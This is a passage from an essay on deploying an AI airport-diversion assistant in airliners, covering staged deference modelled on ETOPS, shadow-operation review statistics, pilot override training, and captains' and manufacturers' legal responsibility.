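Requiring crews to follow the software's choice of airport would make sense for only a few kinds of diversion. A cargo fire that keeps burning is a plausible candidate, because the suppression system lasts a limited time and the delay from comparing airports may be more dangerous than flying to the second-best one. The engine failure with two airports in reach would not qualify, since the crew has time to think and may have information that the software lacks.

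Automatic action is even harder to justify when two alert pilots are on board. It best suits an aircraft whose crew has stopped responding, which is the emergency Garmin designed Autoland for. EASA's 2024 limits would probably stop a trained model long before this stage.

### What shadow operation can show

In shadow operation, the assistant makes a recommendation during a real diversion, but nobody involved in the flight sees it. Reviewers later compare it with the crew's choice. The assistant can also answer hypothetical questions on ordinary flights, such as where to divert if an engine failed now. This supplies many more cases, but there is no crew decision to compare with the assistant's answers.

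Suppose the assistant and the crew chose different airports in 80 of 1,000 real diversions. Reviewers conclude that the assistant was wrong in 30 of these cases, the crew was wrong in 20, and either airport was fine in the other 30. The assistant then made at least 30 errors, and possibly more, because both could have made the same mistake in some of the 920 diversions where they agreed.

If the reviewers check 100 of those 920 cases at random and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the 920, or roughly another 28, could still be mistakes. The assistant therefore made between 30 and 58 errors, and all the uncertainty comes from cases where nobody disagreed. An airline that reviewed only the disagreements would never find a shared mistake such as sending every flight to Hanover.

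At ten minutes each, reviewing the 3,600 cases that might justify deference with a good independent monitor would take 600 hours. Reviewing the 360,000 cases needed without such a monitor would take 60,000 hours, or more than 30 years for one full-time reviewer.

Shadow operation can't show how pilots will act once the advice is on their screen. In the simulated Hamburg closure, pilots who saw recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover more often than those who saw only a plain table. A shadow trial would have recorded only decisions like those made with the plain table. An airline therefore needs to run simulator trials before its crews see the advice in flight, and the errors that reviewers found during shadow operation are good material for those trials.

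### How to interpret acceptances and refusals

An acceptance rate does not measure correctness. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations at each of two airlines, and 100 are wrong at each. Pilots at the first airline refuse exactly those 100. Pilots at the second refuse 100 at random, which on average means ten bad recommendations and 90 good ones. Both airlines report 90% acceptance, but pilots at the first accepted no bad recommendations, while pilots at the second accepted about 90.

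A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because the assistant may have improved or pilots may have stopped checking it. The move to default advice could also raise the rate by itself, since only pilots who refuse the advice must then give a reason. The airline could reduce this bias by also asking for reasons after a random sample of acceptances. Pilots should give their reasons after landing, when doing so can't distract them from the emergency.

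The airline also needs to define what counts as a refusal before it starts tallying them. A crew might accept an airport and change its mind ten minutes later, or choose an airport before the recommendation appears. If the tally affects the airline's approval, people will argue over such cases, as they did over engine shutdowns.

To judge a refusal fairly, reviewers should see both airports and the information available at the time. They should not know which airport the assistant recommended, which one the crew chose, or how the flight ended. Otherwise, a reviewer who trusts the assistant may excuse its mistakes, and one who knows the aircraft landed safely may approve a bad choice. Hiding these facts won't always work, because a reviewer may remember the event or recognise the kind of airport the assistant usually picks.

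Reviewers need to examine a random sample of accepted recommendations in the same way as refusals. Reviewing refusals shows how often pilots corrected the assistant and how often they rejected good advice, but not how many bad recommendations they accepted. Without that number, the airline can't work out whether the pilot's veto helps.

Reviewers can look up whether the other airport's weather worsened, its runway closed or it turned other flights away, but they can't know how the crew would have handled the crosswind there. A safe landing at the chosen airport is also weak evidence of a good decision. If a poor choice causes an accident once in 1,000 times, the other 999 end safely.

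An airline could measure how strongly the assistant's advice influences pilots by randomly varying when the advice appears in simulator sessions. In half of the sessions, the assistant would show its recommendation immediately, and in the other half only after the pilot had entered a choice. Comparing the pilots' final choices in the two groups would show the influence more clearly than any amount of data from ordinary flights could.

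### When to go back, and how far

How far to withdraw deference depends on the cause. If the assistant has a serious fault, every airline using that version should return it to shadow operation, because making its advice optional would leave the faulty advice on the screen, where it could still influence pilots. If the advice is sound but one airline's pilots no longer notice planted errors, that airline could go back one stage while it retrains them.

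If a problem is local, the airline may only need to narrow the assistant's operational domain. For example, if satellite-navigation interference makes the assistant's position data unreliable in one region, the airline can switch it off there and keep using it elsewhere.

Error rates make poor automatic triggers for the same reason as in ETOPS. Suppose the approval allows one wrong recommendation in 1,000, and an airline receives 500 recommendations a year. Even if the assistant exactly meets the limit, the airline has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one error that year, and its measured rate would then be twice the limit or more. Airlines that use the same version should therefore combine their records, and a high rate at one airline should prompt an investigation first.

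If investigators discover a dangerous fault, such as the assistant treating a missing runway report as a dry runway, the authority should withdraw the advice immediately, even if no flight has yet come to harm. The 2018 directive is a good model. Restoring the advice should take longer than withdrawing it, because the manufacturer has to correct the fault and then produce the evidence for that stage again.

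### Updates, fleets and airlines

When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft that already has ETOPS approval, the FAA can allow it to track problems only in the changed systems. This works because engineers can usually say which systems they changed. Retraining a model can change its answers in any situation, so the manufacturer of an AI assistant couldn't safely limit its checks this way.

The new version could instead run in shadow while crews continue to see the old version's output. The manufacturer would also run both versions on all the recorded cases. If they differ on 40 cases out of 20,000, reviewers can examine all 40 without knowing which version gave which answer. This would find new errors only in situations that the records cover. A routine update to runway data would need less checking than a retrained model, though wrong data can be just as dangerous.

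Under ETOPS, airlines should also avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit, because that person could repeat a mistake and disable both. For the same reason, an airline shouldn't update the assistant and its independent monitor on the same night, and different teams should prepare the two updates.

Approval for one fleet should not automatically cover another. The FAA approves specific airframe and engine combinations, and a diversion assistant would similarly need approval for a specific combination of software version, aircraft type and data sources. Landing distances differ between aircraft, and an assistant trained on a short-haul airline's records may have had little data on remote Pacific airports.

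An experienced airline could reasonably get some credit for its record elsewhere. The FAA lets airlines replace some of the year-long waiting periods with other evidence of competence, and most later ETOPS approvals came this way. Maintaining one engine well is decent evidence that an airline will maintain a similar one well, but pilots' sensible use of one assistant is probably weaker evidence that they will use another sensibly, particularly if it displays its advice differently.

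Crews also have to know which stage applies to each flight. Even for an extension from 120 to 138 minutes, FAA rules require maintenance, dispatch and flight crews to be trained on the differences. A pilot who moves between two fleets might see optional advice in one and a required diversion in the other on the same screen, so the screen should display the stage.

### Keeping the ability to refuse

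If the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a pilot receives one real recommendation a year, the pilot has about a 4% chance of seeing a wrong one in a 40-year career. Pilots would have to practise in the simulator how to refuse bad advice, because they would almost never do it in flight.

ETOPS sensibly requires airlines to test another backup that is seldom needed. Some twin-engine aircraft rely on a small auxiliary engine that can start in flight and supply electricity. The airline must periodically test in-flight starts on every aircraft, after two hours in the cold at high altitude. If fewer than 95% of starts succeed over 12 months, the airline should investigate.

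Airlines could test pilots in much the same way. They should test every pilot, and plant a wrong recommendation after a long quiet period instead of at the start of a session, when pilots expect one. Some sessions should include correct advice that looks odd, because pilots who see only wrong advice in training may learn to reject all of it. The results would help the airline estimate how many errors pilots catch and how much good advice they reject.

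Pilots should also practise choosing airports with the assistant switched off, since Casner and colleagues found that thinking skills had declined more than manual ones. A pilot who never compares airports will probably struggle to recognise a bad choice.

### Objections to the scheme

Dividing deference into stages encourages people to move to the next one. Manufacturers could advertise each new stage, and an airline that kept the system's advice optional might seem to have failed. The history of ETOPS partly supports this worry, since the FAA acknowledged growing pressure from airlines to relax the original limit and introduced the 207-minute allowance at the industry's request. However, engine shutdown rates fell to less than half of their 1980s level over the same period, so regulators weren't responding to pressure alone.

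ETOPS also has restraints that a scheme for advice could copy. Airlines with permission to fly beyond 180 minutes must still plan shorter diversions where possible, and the FAA didn't want longer limits to become a reason for closing remote airports. Similarly, an airline might use a diversion assistant to justify less training, fewer dispatchers or a smaller crew. It could then no longer safely stop using the assistant, and a regulator would be reluctant to make it stop. Each approval should therefore require the airline to show that it can still operate with the assistant switched off.

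Another objection is that for some tasks, the system's advice should always remain optional. This is probably right when a passenger falls ill, because the choice of airport may depend on what a doctor on board says and on how to weigh that passenger's chances against the risks to everyone else. Sensible people may disagree about the best airport, so reviewers can't calculate a meaningful error rate. Emergencies such as volcanic ash may also be too rare ever to provide enough cases to evaluate the system.

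The scheme can accommodate this, because no task has to move up a stage. EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system should not be used for, and an approval could name the highest stage allowed for each task. A permanent limit is harder to defend for an uncontrolled cargo fire. If good evidence showed that pilots' checks during such fires caused more deaths than they prevented, keeping the limit would be a mistake. The authority could still require a new application and public consultation before raising the limit.

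The hardest objection to answer is that the middle stages may be less safe than either end. Suppose that crews without an assistant choose wrongly in 10 of 1,000 diversions, and that the assistant alone is also wrong in 10. With default advice, inattentive pilots might catch only one of the assistant's errors and replace five of its correct answers with wrong ones. Together they would make 14 wrong choices, more than either would alone. If the pilots instead caught six errors, the total would fall to nine.

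Before 2003, collision avoidance was in a middle stage of this kind. The rules partly contradicted each other, which allowed one crew over Überlingen to obey its advisory while the other didn't. The danger is greatest when a crew's safety depends on what another crew does, which is seldom true of diversions. But vague instructions about when to follow the assistant could still lead two pilots in the same cockpit to understand their duties differently.

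Default advice could do better or worse than optional advice, depending on the numbers in the example, so an airline should measure those numbers in simulator trials before it introduces default advice. If default advice does worse, the airline should keep the advice optional for most diversions. It could still move the few named emergencies straight to required compliance if each has its own evidence.

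## Who is responsible when a pilot follows or rejects the advice?

An airline that tells its crews to follow an AI assistant by default changes how pilots decide, but the captain is still responsible for the flight under rules much older than the software.

### What the law gives the captain

ICAO's *Rules of the Air*, first adopted in 1948, give the captain "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft", which includes where it goes. They also make the captain responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". That phrase covers flights flown by the first officer, and it applies just as naturally to flights flown by a computer.

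*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats ICAO's sentence on final authority word for word. The US rule, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), adds that the captain is "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft.

Captains may also break rules to keep a flight safe, but the conditions vary. ICAO allows it only where safety makes it absolutely necessary. The US rule allows it only in an emergency that requires immediate action, and only as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can then ask for a written report. Britain kept the EU rule for airline captains after Brexit, published by the CAA as *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander*. It lets the captain take any action he or she considers necessary in an emergency that needs an immediate decision, even if the action departs from the airline's procedures. This wording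 relies more on the captain's judgement than ICAO's does.

The US and British exceptions for emergencies that demand immediate action apply more clearly to a fire than to a slow diversion. Suppose the operations manual tells crews to follow the assistant unless they have a reason not to. The British rule requires captains to ensure that crews comply with the manual, and a captain with half an hour to choose an airport can hardly claim that the emergency demanded immediate action. A captain who rejected the advice would have to rely on final authority and on the manual's own exception, so the airline should word that exception broadly.

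### Two landings on the same runway

In the earlier example of an airliner with one engine shut down, the aircraft could run off the end of the nearer airport's icy runway in two cases. In the first, a fault makes an approved assistant treat a missing runway report as a dry runway, so it recommends the nearer airport and the captain accepts. In the second, the assistant correctly recommends the farther airport, but the captain chooses the nearer one.

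| Who examines it | Captain followed wrong advice | Captain rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigator | How the fault got through testing, and whether the crew could have noticed the missing report | Why the captain doubted the advice, and whether earlier errors or a poor explanation contributed |
| Airline | Whether the crew made the checks in the manual | Whether the captain had a reason other pilots would recognise |
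| Aviation authority | Whether the crew was careless, and whether the approval should stand | Whether the nearer airport was suitable, and whether choosing it was careless |
| Civil court | Whether the assistant was defective and the airline negligent | Whether the captain's choice was negligent, and whether the display misled the crew |

Under ICAO's standards, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. US law also bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. An investigator can therefore list the captain's choice among the causes without blaming the captain, though newspapers and prosecutors may still treat that finding as blame.

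A court or an authority would probably ask what a careful pilot would have done with the same information and time. In the first case, the assistant's approval is evidence that relying on it was reasonable. It's weaker evidence if the manual told crews to read the runway report themselves and this crew had twenty minutes to do so. In the second case, the US rule requiring a twin-engine aircraft to land at the nearest suitable airport favours the captain, unless the icy runway made that airport unsuitable.

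The stored recommendation makes the second case much harder to defend, because investigators have a record that the right answer was on the screen. Without an assistant, the captain would have made a difficult judgement that others could question afterwards. Investigators should also find out how often the assistant had been wrong in similar conditions, because a correct answer from an unreliable assistant gave the captain little reason to change the decision.

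A captain who rejects bad advice and lands safely will probably never be investigated, so refusing brings little credit. It also carries a personal risk, and under default advice the captain has to explain the refusal in writing. Some captains will accept advice they doubt because accepting it is easier to defend.

### The moral crumple zone

A captain can't use final authority well without being able to tell whether the advice is wrong. An airline that asks a captain to defer to a system is telling the captain not to work out an independent answer. If it then blames the captain for missing an error, it is holding the captain responsible for a check it discouraged. The same problem arises if the crew had no time to check, or if the screen didn't show the information that would have revealed the error.

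The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even though the operator had limited control. One of her cases is Air France 447, where the automation disengaged and left the pilots to fly by hand, which they had little practice doing in those conditions. Public attention then focused on the pilots' mistakes.

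Elish built the argument on a few prominent failures, which show that blame can fall this way but not how often. Blame fell differently after some other aviation accidents. Boeing received much of the blame for the 737 MAX crashes, and in 2021 it accepted liability for compensatory damages to the families of those killed in Ethiopia. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company. Japanese courts convicted the trainee controller and the supervisor over the near-collision of 2001, while the captain who had descended against his advisory did not stand trial. That outcome partly fits Elish's account, since the courts convicted only front-line staff.

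The idea also doesn't settle how much responsibility an operator should keep. A captain who had the runway report on the screen and twenty minutes to read it is in a different position from one who had four seconds to counter MCAS.

### Who pays

Passengers rarely need to sue the pilot. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline pay for deaths and injuries up to a fixed limit, whoever was at fault. Above that limit, the airline avoids liability only if it proves that it and its staff were not negligent, or that someone else was solely to blame. An airline that has to pay can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Pilots mainly risk losing their licences, their jobs and, in some countries, their freedom.

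Product liability lets injured people claim directly from the manufacturer. The European Union's revised directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. Claimants must prove that a defect caused the harm, but they do not have to prove negligence. A court may presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

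One of its provisions works against the crumple zone by barring a manufacturer from reducing what it owes a victim because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If the faulty assistant sent the aircraft to an icy runway, the assistant's maker would owe the passengers full compensation even if a more careful captain would have caught the mistake. The companies could still argue among themselves over who bears the final cost.

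State law governs most product liability claims in the United States, and a federal appeals court held in 2016 that federal aviation regulation does not displace all state claims over aircraft design. A manufacturer can therefore use FAA approval as evidence in its defense, but approval does not automatically make it immune. It could face a claim even when the system's advice was correct, if the display was so confusing or gave so many false alerts that crews had learned to ignore it.

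### Accountability at EASA's higher levels

EASA leaves accountability with the human at Levels 1 and 2, although its 2024 guidance lists shared operational authority among the main challenges. That is easy to justify at Level 1, where the person makes every decision, but harder at Level 2B, where the virtual co-pilot makes some decisions relatively independently and the person may learn of them afterwards.

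Responsibility at Level 3 needs a new approach because the system takes most or all of the authority, and existing definitions fit poorly. ICAO defines the captain as a pilot whom the operator or owner puts in command, and a remote pilot as someone who handles the flight controls "as appropriate". A person who waits for alerts from a fleet of drones only loosely matches either definition, and Level 3B has no such person.

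One possible model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and the company behind the system is responsible for its driving. Aviation has time to consider a similar rule. Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

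### What aviation professionals think

The law's emphasis on the captain differs from what many people in the industry consider fair. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports EASA's survey of 231 aviation professionals. When a person and an AI system work as a team, respondents placed responsibility first with the organisation that deploys the system (34%) and least with the person using it (13%). For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%.

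That question followed one of eight imagined scenarios. In the others, AI monitored a pilot's body for signs of workload, started a go-around automatically, helped decide whether an aircraft was airworthy, assigned airlines to terminals, assigned crews to flights, transcribed voice communications, and took over an air traffic controller's role. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7.

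The average across all three ratings was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint, and acceptance alone averaged 4.34. When EASA (2025) announced the results, it presented 4.4 as the average acceptance. It also said that about two-thirds of respondents had rejected at least one scenario by rating its acceptability from 1 to 3, but the count in the report is 171 of 231, or 74%.

Respondents worried most about loss of skill. Comfort fell to 3.62 for the system that replaced the controller, because people expected to lose their abilities through lack of practice and be unable to recover when the system failed. The automatic go-around scored 4.27 for acceptance, so respondents had no clear view on letting a machine abandon a landing. Those who rejected scenarios also asked for a clear line between human and machine accountability, especially for shared tasks.

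These results describe people interested in AI more than they describe pilots. The survey was open to professionals from any part of aviation who had some link to AI, and EASA circulated it partly through its own AI community. It ran for three weeks, ending in January 2024, and more than three-quarters of respondents were senior staff.

### Should the captain only ever receive options?

Pilots' organisations want the person responsible for the result to keep control. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a 2025 joint position by the European and international pilots' bodies, ECA and IFALPA, argues that an AI system should offer options and "never a fixed outcome", and should show how it selected them and how confident it is. Under this position, the pilot should choose one of the options or none, start any action, and be able to override automation that relies on the system.

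ECA and IFALPA argue that if a pilot and a system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and people may then act to avoid blame instead of choosing the safest course. They also argue that a system may give no answer outside its operational domain, or produce a false one without alerting the crew. They object to regulators promoting trust in AI as a kind of branding. In their view, trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of the system's limits, and blind "faith" in it would create new risks.

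Accountability should match control, but offering pilots several options does less to ensure this than the paper implies. In the simulated Hamburg closure, the software marked up to three airports, and most pilots still overlooked the traffic at Hanover. The paper also proposes giving AI the same authority as any normal aircraft system, but collision-avoidance equipment is one such system and it gives a single instruction.

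Requiring pilots to follow guidance is justified where measurements show that crews do more harm by departing from it than by following its errors. When an assistant is very accurate, pilots who overrule it can introduce more errors than they correct. If the errors introduced and corrected were equally dangerous, keeping the pilot's veto would preserve the captain's authority but make passengers less safe.

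A binding rule to follow the advice can also protect pilots, provided the law does not blame them for obeying it. US rules partly do this for collision advisories by letting a pilot leave an assigned altitude to follow one without first getting a new clearance. ICAO's rules, however, do not relieve captains of responsibility for taking the action that will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on an advisory.

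Nobody has yet produced measurements that would justify a binding rule for diversions. The pilots' position is therefore reasonable for most diversions now, but it is hard to defend as a permanent rule for every emergency.

### Protecting crews who report an override

An airline can learn from overrides only if crews report them honestly. Under EU law, an employer generally may not punish staff for what they report, unless the staff acted with wilful misconduct or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Member states also may not bring proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" breaches that they learn about only through such reports, although national criminal law still applies. In the United States, pilots can report to a system run by NASA, and the FAA will usually waive a penalty if the breach was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days.

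These protections suit mistakes better than overrides, which are deliberate. A captain who rejects optional advice breaks no rule, but one who rejects a required diversion knowingly breaks one, and neither promise about inadvertent breaches clearly covers that. Authorities that make advice compulsory should therefore explicitly protect good-faith overrides, even when the advice later proves right. Crews who follow the advice in good faith need the same protection, or fear of blame will push them towards refusing it.

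Reporting duties can also miss the most useful cases, those in which a crew rejects the advice. The CAA requires a report whenever an aircraft has manoeuvred in response to a collision advisory. Read literally, this doesn't cover a crew that ignored the advisory, though other reporting rules may. A rule for diversion advice should cover refusals as well as acceptances.

ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the screen showed. Recordings that allow this could be used to clear a captain who followed a wrong figure, but also to convict one who ignored a correct figure. The two organisations therefore want regulation to keep operational data out of criminal and administrative proceedings against individuals. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would also protect a captain who recklessly overrode the system. Airlines could instead limit routine access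 to a small safety team and release an identified pilot's data only after an accident or with evidence of serious misconduct.
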